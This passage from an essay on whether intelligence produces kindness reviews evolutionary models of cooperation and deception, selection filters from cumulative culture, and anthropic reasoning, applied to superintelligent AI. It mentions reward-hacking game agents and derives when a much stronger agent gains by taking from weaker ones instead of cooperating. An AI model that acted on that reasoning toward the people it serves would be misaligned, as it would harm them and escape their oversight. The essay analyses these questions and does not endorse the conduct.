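If everyone in a study has the same positive level of concern, both formulas predict that helping rises in a straight line with intelligence, so the study's results can't distinguish between them. For a mind with no concern, the first formula predicts that it will help more as it becomes more intelligent, while the second predicts that it will never help.

Because people differ in how much they care about others, researchers can begin to separate caring from intelligence. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their donations, with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists were generally better at reasoning, and the organ donors had more empathy. Both groups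 gave away more of their income than the public did, but when people had to choose between keeping money and giving a larger amount to someone else, the organ donors were the most generous.

Reasoning and empathy each made a difference across the measures of impartial and effective helping, and the combination often predicted the greatest willingness to help. The second formula predicts this combined effect, but the separate effect of reasoning means the first could still be correct. The study can't show what happens when concern is zero, because even its least empathetic participants were people with a human upbringing.

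Twin studies have the same weakness. Researchers compare brothers from one family to remove the influence of upbringing from the comparison, but the same design prevents them from learning what intelligence would do in a mind that never had such an upbringing.

The range of intelligence is also narrow. The lowest band on the Swedish test corresponds to an IQ below 76 and the highest to one above 126. Extrapolating the trend beyond this range to a superintelligence would be a guess even if the superintelligence were human.

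### Dung's reply and Aaronson's best answer

Dung grants that intellect may have helped the scientists in Aaronson's example, who opposed Nazism, see what was wrong with it. But he doesn't expect such insight to change a mind's goals, because he holds that moral knowledge doesn't necessarily motivate. A mind usually has a reason to keep its goals, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve the ones it has now. For example, someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to start supporting the other side.

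The obvious objection is that people do change their goals after reflection. One of Dung's two replies is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't revise. This fits Aaronson's history better than it might seem to, because someone who comes to oppose slavery may already have had sympathy and learned through education that it should extend to more people.

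His other reply is that machines may differ from people. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and train a system to get as much of it as possible. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. They became skilled at pursuing a useless goal, and becoming skilled did not correct the goal.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways intelligence might lead to good behaviour: kindness might be useful to the machine, the machine might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none could be relied on without deliberate design. The repeated games are evidence only for the first. That reason for cooperating disappears once a machine is so powerful that its partners can no longer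 punish it.

Aaronson's best answer is that Dung's argument applies only once a mind has settled goals, because only then does it have a reason to protect them. Before that, the learning that makes a mind intelligent may also shape what its goals become. Aaronson suggests that future AIs may have partial or malleable goals, and Dung himself leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems no matter what reward it was given. If only some rewards can produce broad ability, intelligence and goals might be linked in practice even though a clever paperclip maximizer is possible.

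This answer needs evidence about how artificial minds learn, which studies of people can't provide. It also implies that what a mind is taught matters. A child who learns from people who value kindness may become kinder as they become more capable, but that is no reason to expect the same of an equally capable mind that learned from something else.

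## Models of why social life could produce both traits

A correlation between intelligence and kindness in animals will extend to other minds only if those minds share whatever causes it. Intelligence might itself produce prosocial drives. Cooperation might instead come first and favour intelligent animals, because cooperators have to keep track of partners and avoid cheats. Or both traits might result from the social conditions under which a species evolved, such as group size, shared care and competition.

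| Cause of the correlation | What to expect of a clever mind with no social past |
|---|---|
| Intelligence produces prosocial drives | It will tend to have them |
| Cooperative life selects for intelligence | Its intelligence has some other origin and is no sign of prosocial drives |
| Social ecology produces both | It lacks the usual source of prosocial drives |

Intelligence and kindness could occur together in evolved minds because intelligence produces kindness, because kindness produces intelligence, or because something else, such as social life, produces both. Engineers who built an intelligent mind would get kindness as a result only if intelligence produces it.

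Comparisons between species can't easily separate these explanations. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that a correlation between large brains and large groups could arise because living in large groups favoured larger brains, or because brains that grew for another reason let animals live in larger groups. In a mathematical model, researchers choose the causes and can change one at a time, so they can learn what could have produced the correlation, but not what actually did.

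### When helping pays

Helping costs the helper something, so natural selection tends to remove it unless the benefit finds its way back to the helper or the helper's genes. Nowak, in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006), gives a condition for each of the main routes. For help between relatives, the condition is Hamilton's rule:

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, the chance that they share a gene by descent. The value of r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If c is 1 and b is 3, selection favours helping a full sister (r times b is 1.5, which is more than 1) but not a cousin (r times b is 0.375, which is less than 1).

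Unrelated animals can gain by helping each other in turn, as players do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and that each round leads to another with probability w. Cooperating earns b − c in every round, while always defecting earns b only once, so cooperation pays if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

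Reputation works similarly, with w replaced by the chance that others know how someone has behaved. Animals may also choose their partners. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that nobody then needs to repay a helper whom others have seen, because being chosen for a productive partnership is enough of a reward.

These routes differ in how much thought they require. An ant can help its sisters without remembering anything about them, whereas an animal that trades favours has to recognize its partners and recall what they did. Kin selection can therefore produce very helpful animals that aren't clever. None of the conditions for helping includes a motive, but selection may create motives that make animals help when those conditions are met. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, lists sympathy, gratitude and guilt among the emotions that lead people to start cooperating and to return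 favours.

### Neural networks that evolved to play games

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated populations of 50 small neural networks to test whether cooperation could drive the evolution of intelligence. Each network took in its own and its opponent's payoffs from the previous round and output a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten cognitive nodes, which did the calculating, and up to ten context nodes, which gave it a memory of the cognitive nodes' earlier states. A network without any of these nodes always cooperated or always defected.

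In each generation, every network played a repeated game against every other. Its fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty for its number of nodes, which the researchers used to measure intelligence. Fitter networks left more offspring, and mutations could add or remove nodes. The researchers simulated each of two games ten times, for 50,000 generations each time. A player's payoffs were as follows.

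| | Both cooperate | Player cooperates alone | Player defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

In the snowdrift game, two drivers find their road blocked by snow. Each would prefer the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. Some cooperation therefore survives even when the game lasts a single round. With these payoffs, about a quarter of moves are cooperative, whereas none are in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

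Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising in the prisoner's dilemma, and when cooperation was just above the one-round level in the snowdrift game. Many networks evolved strategies like tit-for-tat, often retaliating only after more than one defection. Others cooperated at first and then defected. As strategies grew more complex, selection favoured even more complex ones that could beat them. Cooperation can therefore favour intelligence, at least in these games.

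But intelligence did little to increase cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average (a rank correlation of −0.23). In the snowdrift game, they cooperated very slightly more (0.009). In both games, their level of cooperation varied more and reached higher peaks, but the peaks didn't last. Once cooperation was common, networks that always cooperated could spread, since they did well without the penalty for extra nodes. Defectors and less generous strategies then exploited them.

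The model therefore supports the idea that cooperative life selects for intelligence, but it does not generally support the idea that intelligence makes minds more cooperative. We can't use it to study prosocial drives directly, because each network has only a probability of cooperating and nothing that corresponds to a motive. McNally and colleagues add that close kinship may hinder the evolution of intelligence, because unconditional helpers can take over among close relatives, and then nobody needs to be able to tell cooperators from cheats.

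Two of the same researchers then asked whether cooperation also favours lying. The model in McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, has three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help, honest defectors never help, and deceivers never help but pay a cost, d, to hide it. In the simplest case, where conditional cooperators always recognize an honest defector, a rare deceiver does better than the cooperators around it if

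bq − d > b − c

where q is the chance that the deception works. If b is 3, c is 1 and d is 0.2, a deceiver has to fool its partners more than about 73% of the time.

If deception stays equally effective however common it becomes, deceivers that spread destroy the cooperation they depend on, and honest defectors replace them. Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if deception becomes less effective as it spreads, for example because cooperators learn to spot it. Species that cooperate in more ways should then also deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this in 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 for whether its members form coalitions, share food and help raise others' young. More cooperative species did deceive more often, after controlling for ancestry, the amount of research on each species and neocortex size. Neocortex size had no significant effect of its own. The records of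 deception are mostly anecdotes, so this is only tentative evidence that the social life that makes animals helpful also makes them good at exploiting help.

### Know-how or manipulation

Two accounts of human intelligence emphasise opposite sides of this mixture. The cognitive niche hypothesis, which Tooby and DeVore proposed in 1987 and Pinker defends, links intelligence to cooperation. Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, armour and speed. These defences take many generations to change, but humans can invent ways round them within hours. Pinker quotes a description of Yanomamö hunters who fill an armadillo's burrow with smoke, seal the exits where it escapes and listen at the ground for movement. Such a hunt requires knowledge, language and cooperation, and Pinker argues that each makes the others more valuable.

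People also lose little by sharing knowledge, since someone who teaches fishing still knows how to fish. If the teacher loses 1 unit by giving a lesson and the pupil gains 100, and the pupil can return the favour on the same terms, w only has to exceed 1%. Intelligence can therefore make it much easier for cooperation, and the emotions that support it, to evolve.

This is the best argument in these models that intelligence produces prosocial drives. But it depends on natural selection, with people inclined to share leaving more descendants over many generations. It gives no reason to think an individual mind starts to care about others as it learns more, so it doesn't apply to an intelligent mind whose ancestors never went through that selection, or one that had no ancestors.

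The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which Nicholas Humphrey began and Byrne and Whiten developed, links intelligence to manipulation. On this view, primates became clever because they compete with members of their own group for food and mates. The psychologist Diana Fleischman defends the hypothesis in Nautilus, arguing that cooperation is less mentally demanding because a partner who wants to cooperate makes their wishes easy to guess. She notes that ants, termites and naked mole rats cooperate more than almost any other animals and aren't known for high intelligence.

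Her examples fit kin selection, but they don't count against the idea that cooperation among non-relatives requires intelligence. Dunbar and Shultz raise another difficulty in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017). If group life mainly exposes an animal to exploitation, it is hard to see why primates form close-knit groups. Cooperation must offer some benefit before there is anything to exploit, so the two hypotheses are probably each partly true. That isn't enough to support the linking claim, because skill at manipulation is a poor sign of kindness.

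### What made human brains large

Both hypotheses assume that other people were an important reason the human brain grew. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) found otherwise. In its model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain uses more energy but holds more skills, which she uses to get food. She may face nature alone, face it with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner against another pair. The researchers tried different mixtures of these challenges to find the one that produced brains and bodies of human size.

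The mixture that best fit humans was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. These percentages describe how often individuals face each kind of challenge, not how much each contributed to brain growth. In the scenarios that matched human ancestors, ecological challenges made brains larger and cooperation made them smaller, because individuals who can rely on a partner's skills need fewer of their own. Neanderthals, who had larger brains, fit best with 80% ecological and 20% cooperative challenges. When groups competed fairly often and their members also cooperated a lot, an arms race in brain size could start, but it didn't lead to stable, large brains. Competition between individuals didn't produce human-sized brains and bodies either.

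For brains to reach human size, learning also had to remain useful as people became more skilled, perhaps because they could draw on knowledge others had built up.

Later versions of the model changed the explanation further. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, found that selection in the model never acts directly on brain size but favours fertility, which depends on the number of ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg. When foraging is difficult and learning is rewarding, the body develops in such a way that mutations for more follicles tend to enlarge the brain too. The lack of direct selection on brain size follows partly from the model's assumption that brain size does not affect survival. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the predictions with fossils and found a fairly good match for our own species, but unrealistic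 swings in brain size for *Homo habilis* and *Homo ergaster*. In their account, as in the original, neither cooperation nor competition caused the expansion.

If González-Forero and Gardner's model is right, human intelligence and kindness may have had different causes. They suggest that extensive cooperation could have shaped how people think even though it didn't enlarge their brains. Our ancestors would then have become clever because they had to find food, and kind because they worked together. A species whose members found food alone could have become clever without becoming kind.

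Cooperation favours larger networks in one set of simulations and smaller brains in the other because the payoffs differ. In the games that McNally and colleagues used, intelligence helps a player decide whom to trust. In the brain-size model, it helps a player get food, and a partner's intelligence can substitute for the player's own. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) found that even in a single game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, strategies evolved towards cooperation or defection depending on conditions such as the mutation rate and how quickly the population was replaced. Natural selection can therefore link intelligence to cooperation, but only in some social conditions.

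### When one player is much stronger

A defender of the linking claim can reply that these conditions aren't peculiar to animals, since any mind that lives among other agents will meet some of those agents repeatedly and have something to gain from working with them. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some support. It describes an artificial agent designed to infer what others want, and cooperation emerged when that agent took part in evolutionary simulations.

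But the reply predicts cooperation that benefits the cooperator, which doesn't require a prosocial drive. A more intelligent mind may even have less use for such a drive. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* models agents that can either follow one rule in every game or give up some of their payoff to work out whether they will meet their partner again. An agent that works this out can cooperate in repeated games and defect in one-off games. A general inclination to help may partly substitute for that calculation, which would fit Kanazawa and Fontaine's finding that more intelligent people defect more in one-off games.

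The reply also assumes that the players need each other. Nowak notes that direct reciprocity works only if both sides are able to help. Suppose that a strong agent pays c in each round to help a weaker one and gets help worth β in return. If it stops helping, the weaker agent stops too, but the strong agent can still take something worth t in each later round by force. Continuing to cooperate pays if

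(β − c)/(1 − w) > β + wt/(1 − w), which simplifies to w(β − t) > c.

If c is 1, β is 5 and w is 0.9, a strong agent that can take nothing by force should cooperate, because wβ is 4.5, which is more than c. If it can take 4 by force, it should not cooperate, because w(β − 4) is 0.9, which is less than c. If the weaker agent's help is worth less than what the strong agent must give up to keep it helping, the strong agent should not cooperate, however long the relationship lasts.

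Experiments with unequal players give a milder version of this result. In *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, people paid an average of 9.0 units into a shared fund when inequality was weak and 5.1 when it was strong. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, some people in the better position got more than full cooperation would have given them. However, *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports that it made little difference whether one player had two or three times as much as the other. These experiments are a weak guide to a far larger gap in power, because all the players were people with ordinary feelings about fairness and no way of just taking what they wanted.

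A very powerful mind might still have equals, and might treat weaker agents well to keep a good reputation among those equals. That would protect the weak only if the equals cared how the weak were treated, or took it as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. The equals might instead cooperate only with one another. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agent cooperates with those it infers are like itself. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*. Some evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves they used to recognize their own kind and resist outsiders.

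## Cumulative culture as a filter on observed minds

The players in these models can learn everything they need in one lifetime, but science builds on the work of earlier generations. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* that no one could split the atom alone from scratch, or even conceive of doing so without centuries of earlier work. The same is true of asking what minds in general are like, which requires writing, statistics, some biology and enough surplus food to support people who study the question.

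Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. It is much older than science. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) gives the example of the !Kung of the Kalahari, who need to know which plants are edible in each season, how to find water, and how to make bows and arrow poison. The Inuit have the same kind of brain but need quite different knowledge, and both peoples learn most of what they need to know from earlier generations.

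Most animal culture doesn't build up like this. Young rats come to like foods they have smelled on other rats' fur, but any rat could have found those foods for itself. Boyd and Richerson explain the limit with an imaginary early human who discovers how to strike useful flakes from a stone. Its companions spend time near the same stones, so some of them discover flaking too. But if one of them finds a better method, the improvement is lost when it dies, because the others each have to discover flaking for themselves. Improvements accumulate only if learners can copy what a skilled individual does and then improve on it.

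How much knowledge accumulates depends heavily on how much is lost in copying. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction τ of everything it knows. Its knowledge eventually levels off at 1/(1 − τ) units, which is 2 units if τ is 50%, about 7 if it is 85%, and 100 if it is 99%.

### The filter argument

The accurate copying that cumulative culture depends on seems to require tolerance, teaching and trust. Skilled individuals have to let learners stand close and watch, and may have to slow down or correct mistakes. Learners have to believe things they can't check. If no species can accumulate knowledge without these traits, then every civilisation will be social, whether or not intelligence itself favours kindness. Clever, uncaring species might be common, but none would accumulate enough knowledge to study minds. Humans could then find that they are both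 clever and moral without learning anything about how often the two go together.

Statisticians call this problem selection on a common effect. Suppose intelligence and sociality are each graded 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally common, so the traits are unrelated. A species develops science if its two grades total at least 5. Only three combinations qualify: (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). These species average 2.67 on each trait, while the others average 1.67.

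Members of any scientific species will therefore find that they are both cleverer and more social than the average species, which suggests that the two traits go together. A traveller who visited only scientific species would instead find that the more intelligent ones are less social on average, since the species with an intelligence of 2 all have a sociality of 3, while those with an intelligence of 3 average only 2.5. Neither trait affects the other, and both patterns come from how the observer found the cases.

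This filter affects the human case much more than the others. Ravens and octopuses didn't have to develop science for humans to study them, so the filter doesn't make ravens' failure to help any less informative. Chimpanzees are an intermediate case because they probably share some of the traits that humans needed for science, inherited from a common ancestor.

### What the filter does to the evidence

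Suppose 20% of intelligent species are prosocial if intelligence and kindness are unconnected, and 80% are if the two are linked. If every intelligent species had the same chance of reaching civilisation, finding that one civilisation was prosocial would give a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, in favour of the link.

Now suppose that uncaring species reach civilisation a tenth as often as prosocial ones and, for simplicity, that all prosocial species succeed. If there is a link, 800 prosocial and 20 uncaring species out of 1,000 intelligent species become civilisations, so 97.6% of civilisations are prosocial. If there is no link, 200 prosocial and 80 uncaring species become civilisations, so 71.4% are prosocial. The likelihood ratio is 97.6/71.4, or about 1.37.

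Anna initially gives the linking claim a probability of 25%. The table shows how she updates when she learns that one civilisation is prosocial.

| Uncaring species' chance of civilisation, relative to prosocial species | Prosocial civilisations if there is a link | Prosocial civilisations if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Anna's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 20% | 4 | 57% |
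| Half | 89% | 33% | 2.67 | 47% |
| A tenth | 97.6% | 71.4% | 1.37 | 31% |
| A hundredth | 99.8% | 96.2% | 1.04 | 26% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 | 25% |

In the last row, Anna learns nothing from the observation. All of these figures are conditional on some civilisation existing to make the observation. Whether the existence of a civilisation is itself evidence is a separate question.

A partial filter also makes exceptions more informative. With no filter, finding an uncaring civilisation would count against the link by 4 to 1. If uncaring species get through a tenth as often as caring ones, it would count against the link by almost 12 to 1, because uncaring civilisations would make up 29% of all civilisations without a link and only 2.4% with one. But nobody has found a second civilisation of either kind.

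### Children, chimpanzees and a puzzle box

With only one civilisation to study, nobody can measure how often uncaring species pass the filter, but researchers can compare animals that build on one another's discoveries with animals that don't. For *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. Sliding a door aside gave a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

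After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four more had reached the second. Trained demonstrators in other groups made little difference. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none the third. The children had only two and a half hours, but 15 of the 35 reached the third stage.

The children treated the box as a shared activity. On 23 occasions one child told another what to do, for example which button to push, and on 215 occasions a child gave away a sticker. Dean and colleagues saw no clear teaching and no voluntary gifts of food in the other species. The table shows how many of the children at each stage had received help or mostly copied what they had seen others do.

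| Highest stage reached | Children | Received teaching | Mostly copied | Received gifts | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

A child's progress had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the teaching it received, 0.54 with the gifts it received and 0.41 with how much it copied. Dean and colleagues argue that the help contributed to the success. They see no reason why a child's brightness should lead other children to teach it or give it stickers, though a bright child might both copy more and solve more.

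This argument is stronger for teaching than for gifts. Children could give away stickers only after someone had opened the box, so children in successful groups would have received more gifts and also seen more solutions, even if the gifts did nothing. There is also no obvious way for a sticker to help a child solve the puzzle. Dean and colleagues interpret the gifts as a sign that the givers understood others shared their goal. Such correlations can easily mislead. Children who lost more stickers to scroungers also did better, with a correlation of 0.80, presumably because successful children had more to take.

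Cumulative culture, by definition, goes beyond what one individual could invent, but Dean and colleagues gave the box only to groups of children, so they didn't show that a child working alone would have failed. A later paper is titled *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning: case not closed*. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also cautioned that chimpanzees can imitate and behave prosocially, and that the results don't show that they lack cumulative culture altogether.

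### Why accumulation rarely starts

Tolerance and teaching may help accumulation along, but it also has to start somewhere. Boyd and Richerson modelled a useful skill that an individual has a probability p of working out alone. The skill is worth D. In each generation there is a probability e that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. The ability to copy costs its owner K, and each copier observes one member of the previous generation. If copying a skill takes as much effort as working it out, a rare copier does better than the individuals around it when

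p(1 − e)(1 − p)D > K

Once copying is common, it survives under a much easier condition:

p(1 − e)(1 − p)D / (e + (1 − e)p) > K

If p is 5%, e is 1% and D is 10, the left side is about 0.47 in the first condition and 7.9 in the second. An ability whose upkeep lowers fitness by 2 would be well worth having in a population of copiers, but it could not spread from a few individuals, because the first copiers would rarely find anyone worth copying.

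Boyd and Richerson therefore suspect that the ability to copy began as a side effect of something else. One candidate is the ability to understand that others have beliefs and goals, which may have evolved because it helps an animal predict what its companions will do. Intelligence and social life don't seem to be enough to produce copying. Capuchins have both, yet in the laboratory experiments that Boyd and Richerson cite, they didn't learn new behaviour by watching others. The filter argument is complicated by the possibility that understanding others' goals may have started accumulation, because an animal can use that understanding to deceive others as well as to help them.

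In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated the evolution of brain size, knowledge and group size. Individuals live in 50 groups and can learn alone or from others. A larger brain can hold more knowledge but raises the risk of death, while knowledge lowers it. After 200,000 generations, most simulated species still relied mainly on learning alone, but in a few, knowledge, brains and groups had all grown together. The researchers counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual learning alone had less than a 0.1% chance of matching the average member's knowledge.

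When the simulations began with individuals who learned alone, cumulative culture evolved only if copying was almost perfect. When they began with social learners, about 85% accuracy could be enough. Cumulative culture was also more likely if the ancestors were good at learning alone, if knowledge greatly improved survival, and if individuals had fairly similar numbers of offspring. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, populations tended to evolve large brains but little copying, and they often died out. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare the favourable conditions to near-monogamy or cooperative breeding. Shared care, which was associated with helping in the primate experiments, may therefore also make civilisation more likely.

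The model partly supports the filter argument. It includes teaching and tolerance only as part of a single number, the accuracy of copying, so anything else that raised that number would have the same effect. The simulated individuals have no motives, so the model can't show that accumulation requires a prosocial drive.

### Skills that individuals failed to invent

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenge the view, held by many researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they could not have worked out alone.

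Bridges and colleagues built boxes in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours without a demonstrator, and no bee opened one. Even the future demonstrators wouldn't push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside trained ones, and five learned to open the boxes without ever receiving a reward for the first step. Three of the five learned from a bee from another colony, so close kinship wasn't necessary.

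In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 sanctuary chimpanzees a machine that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and let the drawer close. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and within two months 14 other chimpanzees had learned the skill. Each had been close by for at least nine successful attempts before managing it.

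Neither experiment required the demonstrators to teach. They worked for their own food, and others learned by staying close. This suggests that tolerating others nearby can be enough to pass on a difficult skill. But the researchers had made tolerance easier by requiring each chimpanzee to leave the machine to find another ball, which made it hard for a high-ranking animal to keep the others away.

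Both experiments also cover only one step of accumulation, and human trainers supplied the invention. A bee or a chimpanzee might have solved the problem alone with more time. Even so, van Leeuwen and colleagues doubt that a lack of social transmission keeps other animals from developing cumulative culture.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and grow more complex over time. But animal cultures eventually stop developing, while human culture can keep going. Morgan suggests that humans can carry out long plans with nested goals. Even cooking breakfast involves collecting the pots, adding the ingredients in the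 right order and watching the temperature, each of which has its own steps.

If Morgan and Feldman are right that most species are held back by a limit on their thinking, an uncaring species with open-ended thought might get through the filter, though its members would still need one another's discoveries to build on. *The origins of human cumulative culture* instead treats wide cooperation as central to accumulation. It emphasises the social life of hunter-gatherers, who lived as equals, moved between camps and cooperated with people they weren't related to. This let them divide knowledge among specialists.

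### How leaky is the filter?

Defenders of the linking claim have reason to hope that uncaring species could pass the filter, because the more easily such species could have reached civilisation, the more strongly human kindness supports the claim.

Some experiments with people suggest that cumulative culture requires less than the filter argument assumes. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, 700 people in 70 "microsocieties" made paper aeroplanes, and the researchers varied whether they could copy one another's actions or products. Cumulative learning did not always depend on the kinds of social information that researchers had considered essential. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests a limit to such results. Rough copying may be enough for a simple tool whose design reveals how to make it, but a vaccine reveals less about how to make another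 than a finished pot does.

The skills a species learns socially needn't be kind either. According to *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, almost any such skill could drive the evolution of larger brains if it is mentally demanding, hard to copy and good for reproduction. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe one model in which males learn better strategies for competing over females. A species could become very clever by accumulating ways to outwit rivals.

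Self-interest could also replace kindness as a reason to share knowledge. Masters might teach apprentices for a fee, and traders might tell the truth to protect their reputations. Members of a species with ten-thousand-year lifespans might accumulate a good deal of science with hardly any help. But an uncaring species would have to use payment or threats to protect much of the exchange that kinder species get with less effort, so it might succeed less often. We can only guess whether that means half as often or a hundredth as often, and in Anna's table the difference is between substantial evidence and almost none.

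The filter may also select for only a narrow kind of kindness, because culture may need only tolerance within the group. Human knowledge grew in societies that also fought wars and kept slaves. A filter this narrow would explain loyalty to companions but not concern for strangers. If concern for strangers did not affect a species' chances of developing civilisation, finding it in humans would be unfiltered evidence, with the full ratio of 4 from the example. But people show such concern unevenly, so the observation is less clear.

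The group also has to be fairly large. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that small or isolated populations can lose skills, as researchers think happened with complex tools in Tasmania. Tolerance confined to a family or a single camp would probably not be enough, but trade between wary neighbours might be, and it wouldn't require them to care about one another.

### If high intelligence needs culture

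The filter argument assumes that clever, uncaring species exist but fail to reach civilisation. There may be few such species to filter out, because high intelligence may depend on culture. In simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, accumulated knowledge made larger brains a net advantage, and larger brains could then hold more knowledge. If so, the filter would be part of the mechanism that produces very intelligent species.

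The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* describes tests that Michael Tomasello's team gave to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did better than the apes only at social learning. This is some evidence that much of the gap between adult humans and apes comes from what people learn from one another.

This reply supports the defender on an important point. If social life is necessary for culture, and culture for high intelligence, then the connection between high intelligence and social life is real among evolved species, not an illusion created by the filter. Anna would be right to expect the next highly intelligent evolved species to be social, though whether it also had prosocial drives would depend on what kind of social life culture requires.

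But if cooperative life comes first and intelligence follows, we still have no reason to expect kindness in a mind that became intelligent by another route. Such routes may exist even among animals. In the same simulations, some species evolved larger brains while learning mostly alone. Among real animals, most octopus species became intelligent without living in lasting groups.

### Receiving culture without the traits that built it

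If every member of a species learned from others but never shared knowledge, there would soon be little left to learn. A single mind that never shared could still learn from others that did. The filter therefore limits which populations can build a culture, but not which minds can learn from one.

Dean and colleagues' main argument for the value of help depends on the fact that the helper and the learner were different children, so a child's success was associated with the kindness of others. Their experiment doesn't show that the learner had to be kind in return. The five successful bees gave their demonstrators nothing. Callous adults are on average about as intelligent as other adults, and a callous student can learn chemistry from a patient teacher. Books make this easier, because a reader doesn't need the author's tolerance and can use the knowledge for purposes the author would have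 hated.

Acquiring culture may still require some social traits. A learner has to pay attention to others and work out what they are trying to do. A child who took no interest in people would probably miss much of what they had to teach. But a mind can be interested, as a spy can be, in what others know without caring what happens to them.

A recipient may also acquire more than practical knowledge. Human culture includes moral rules, stories about kindness and arguments for treating strangers well, so anyone who learns enough of it will learn what people value. Knowing these values is different from sharing them, though a child's upbringing often produces both. Language models learn from what people have written but have no human childhood, so researchers can begin to use them to study whether the two also occur together without one.

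## Selection by the existence of observers

Everyone who studies minds comes from a planet where intelligent observers evolved. This would be true even if intelligence had failed to evolve on almost every other planet with life. Evidence comes only from places where someone exists to gather it, and philosophers call the resulting bias an observation selection effect.

The physicist Brandon Carter introduced the idea with the example of a barn that is losing wheat. The owner suspects either mice or rats, sets a trap and catches a mouse. This is little evidence against rats if the trap is too small for a rat, because it would probably have caught a mouse whichever animal was eating most of the wheat. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) applies the same reasoning to life. Finding life on Earth is not good evidence that life is common, as finding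 it on a randomly chosen planet would be, because the first planet we could examine had to be one with life on it.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) applies this point to an argument about engineering. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Their argument assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. But even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere.

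### Two ways to reason from existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the population they take themselves to represent. Under the self-indication assumption, their existence also favours hypotheses with many observers over those with few, other things being equal.

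Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and Anna thinks intelligence is as likely to have evolved on 100 of them as on only one. All civilisations are the same size, and Anna knows nothing that would distinguish hers from any others.

| | Intelligence on 100 planets | Intelligence on 1 planet |
|---|---|---|
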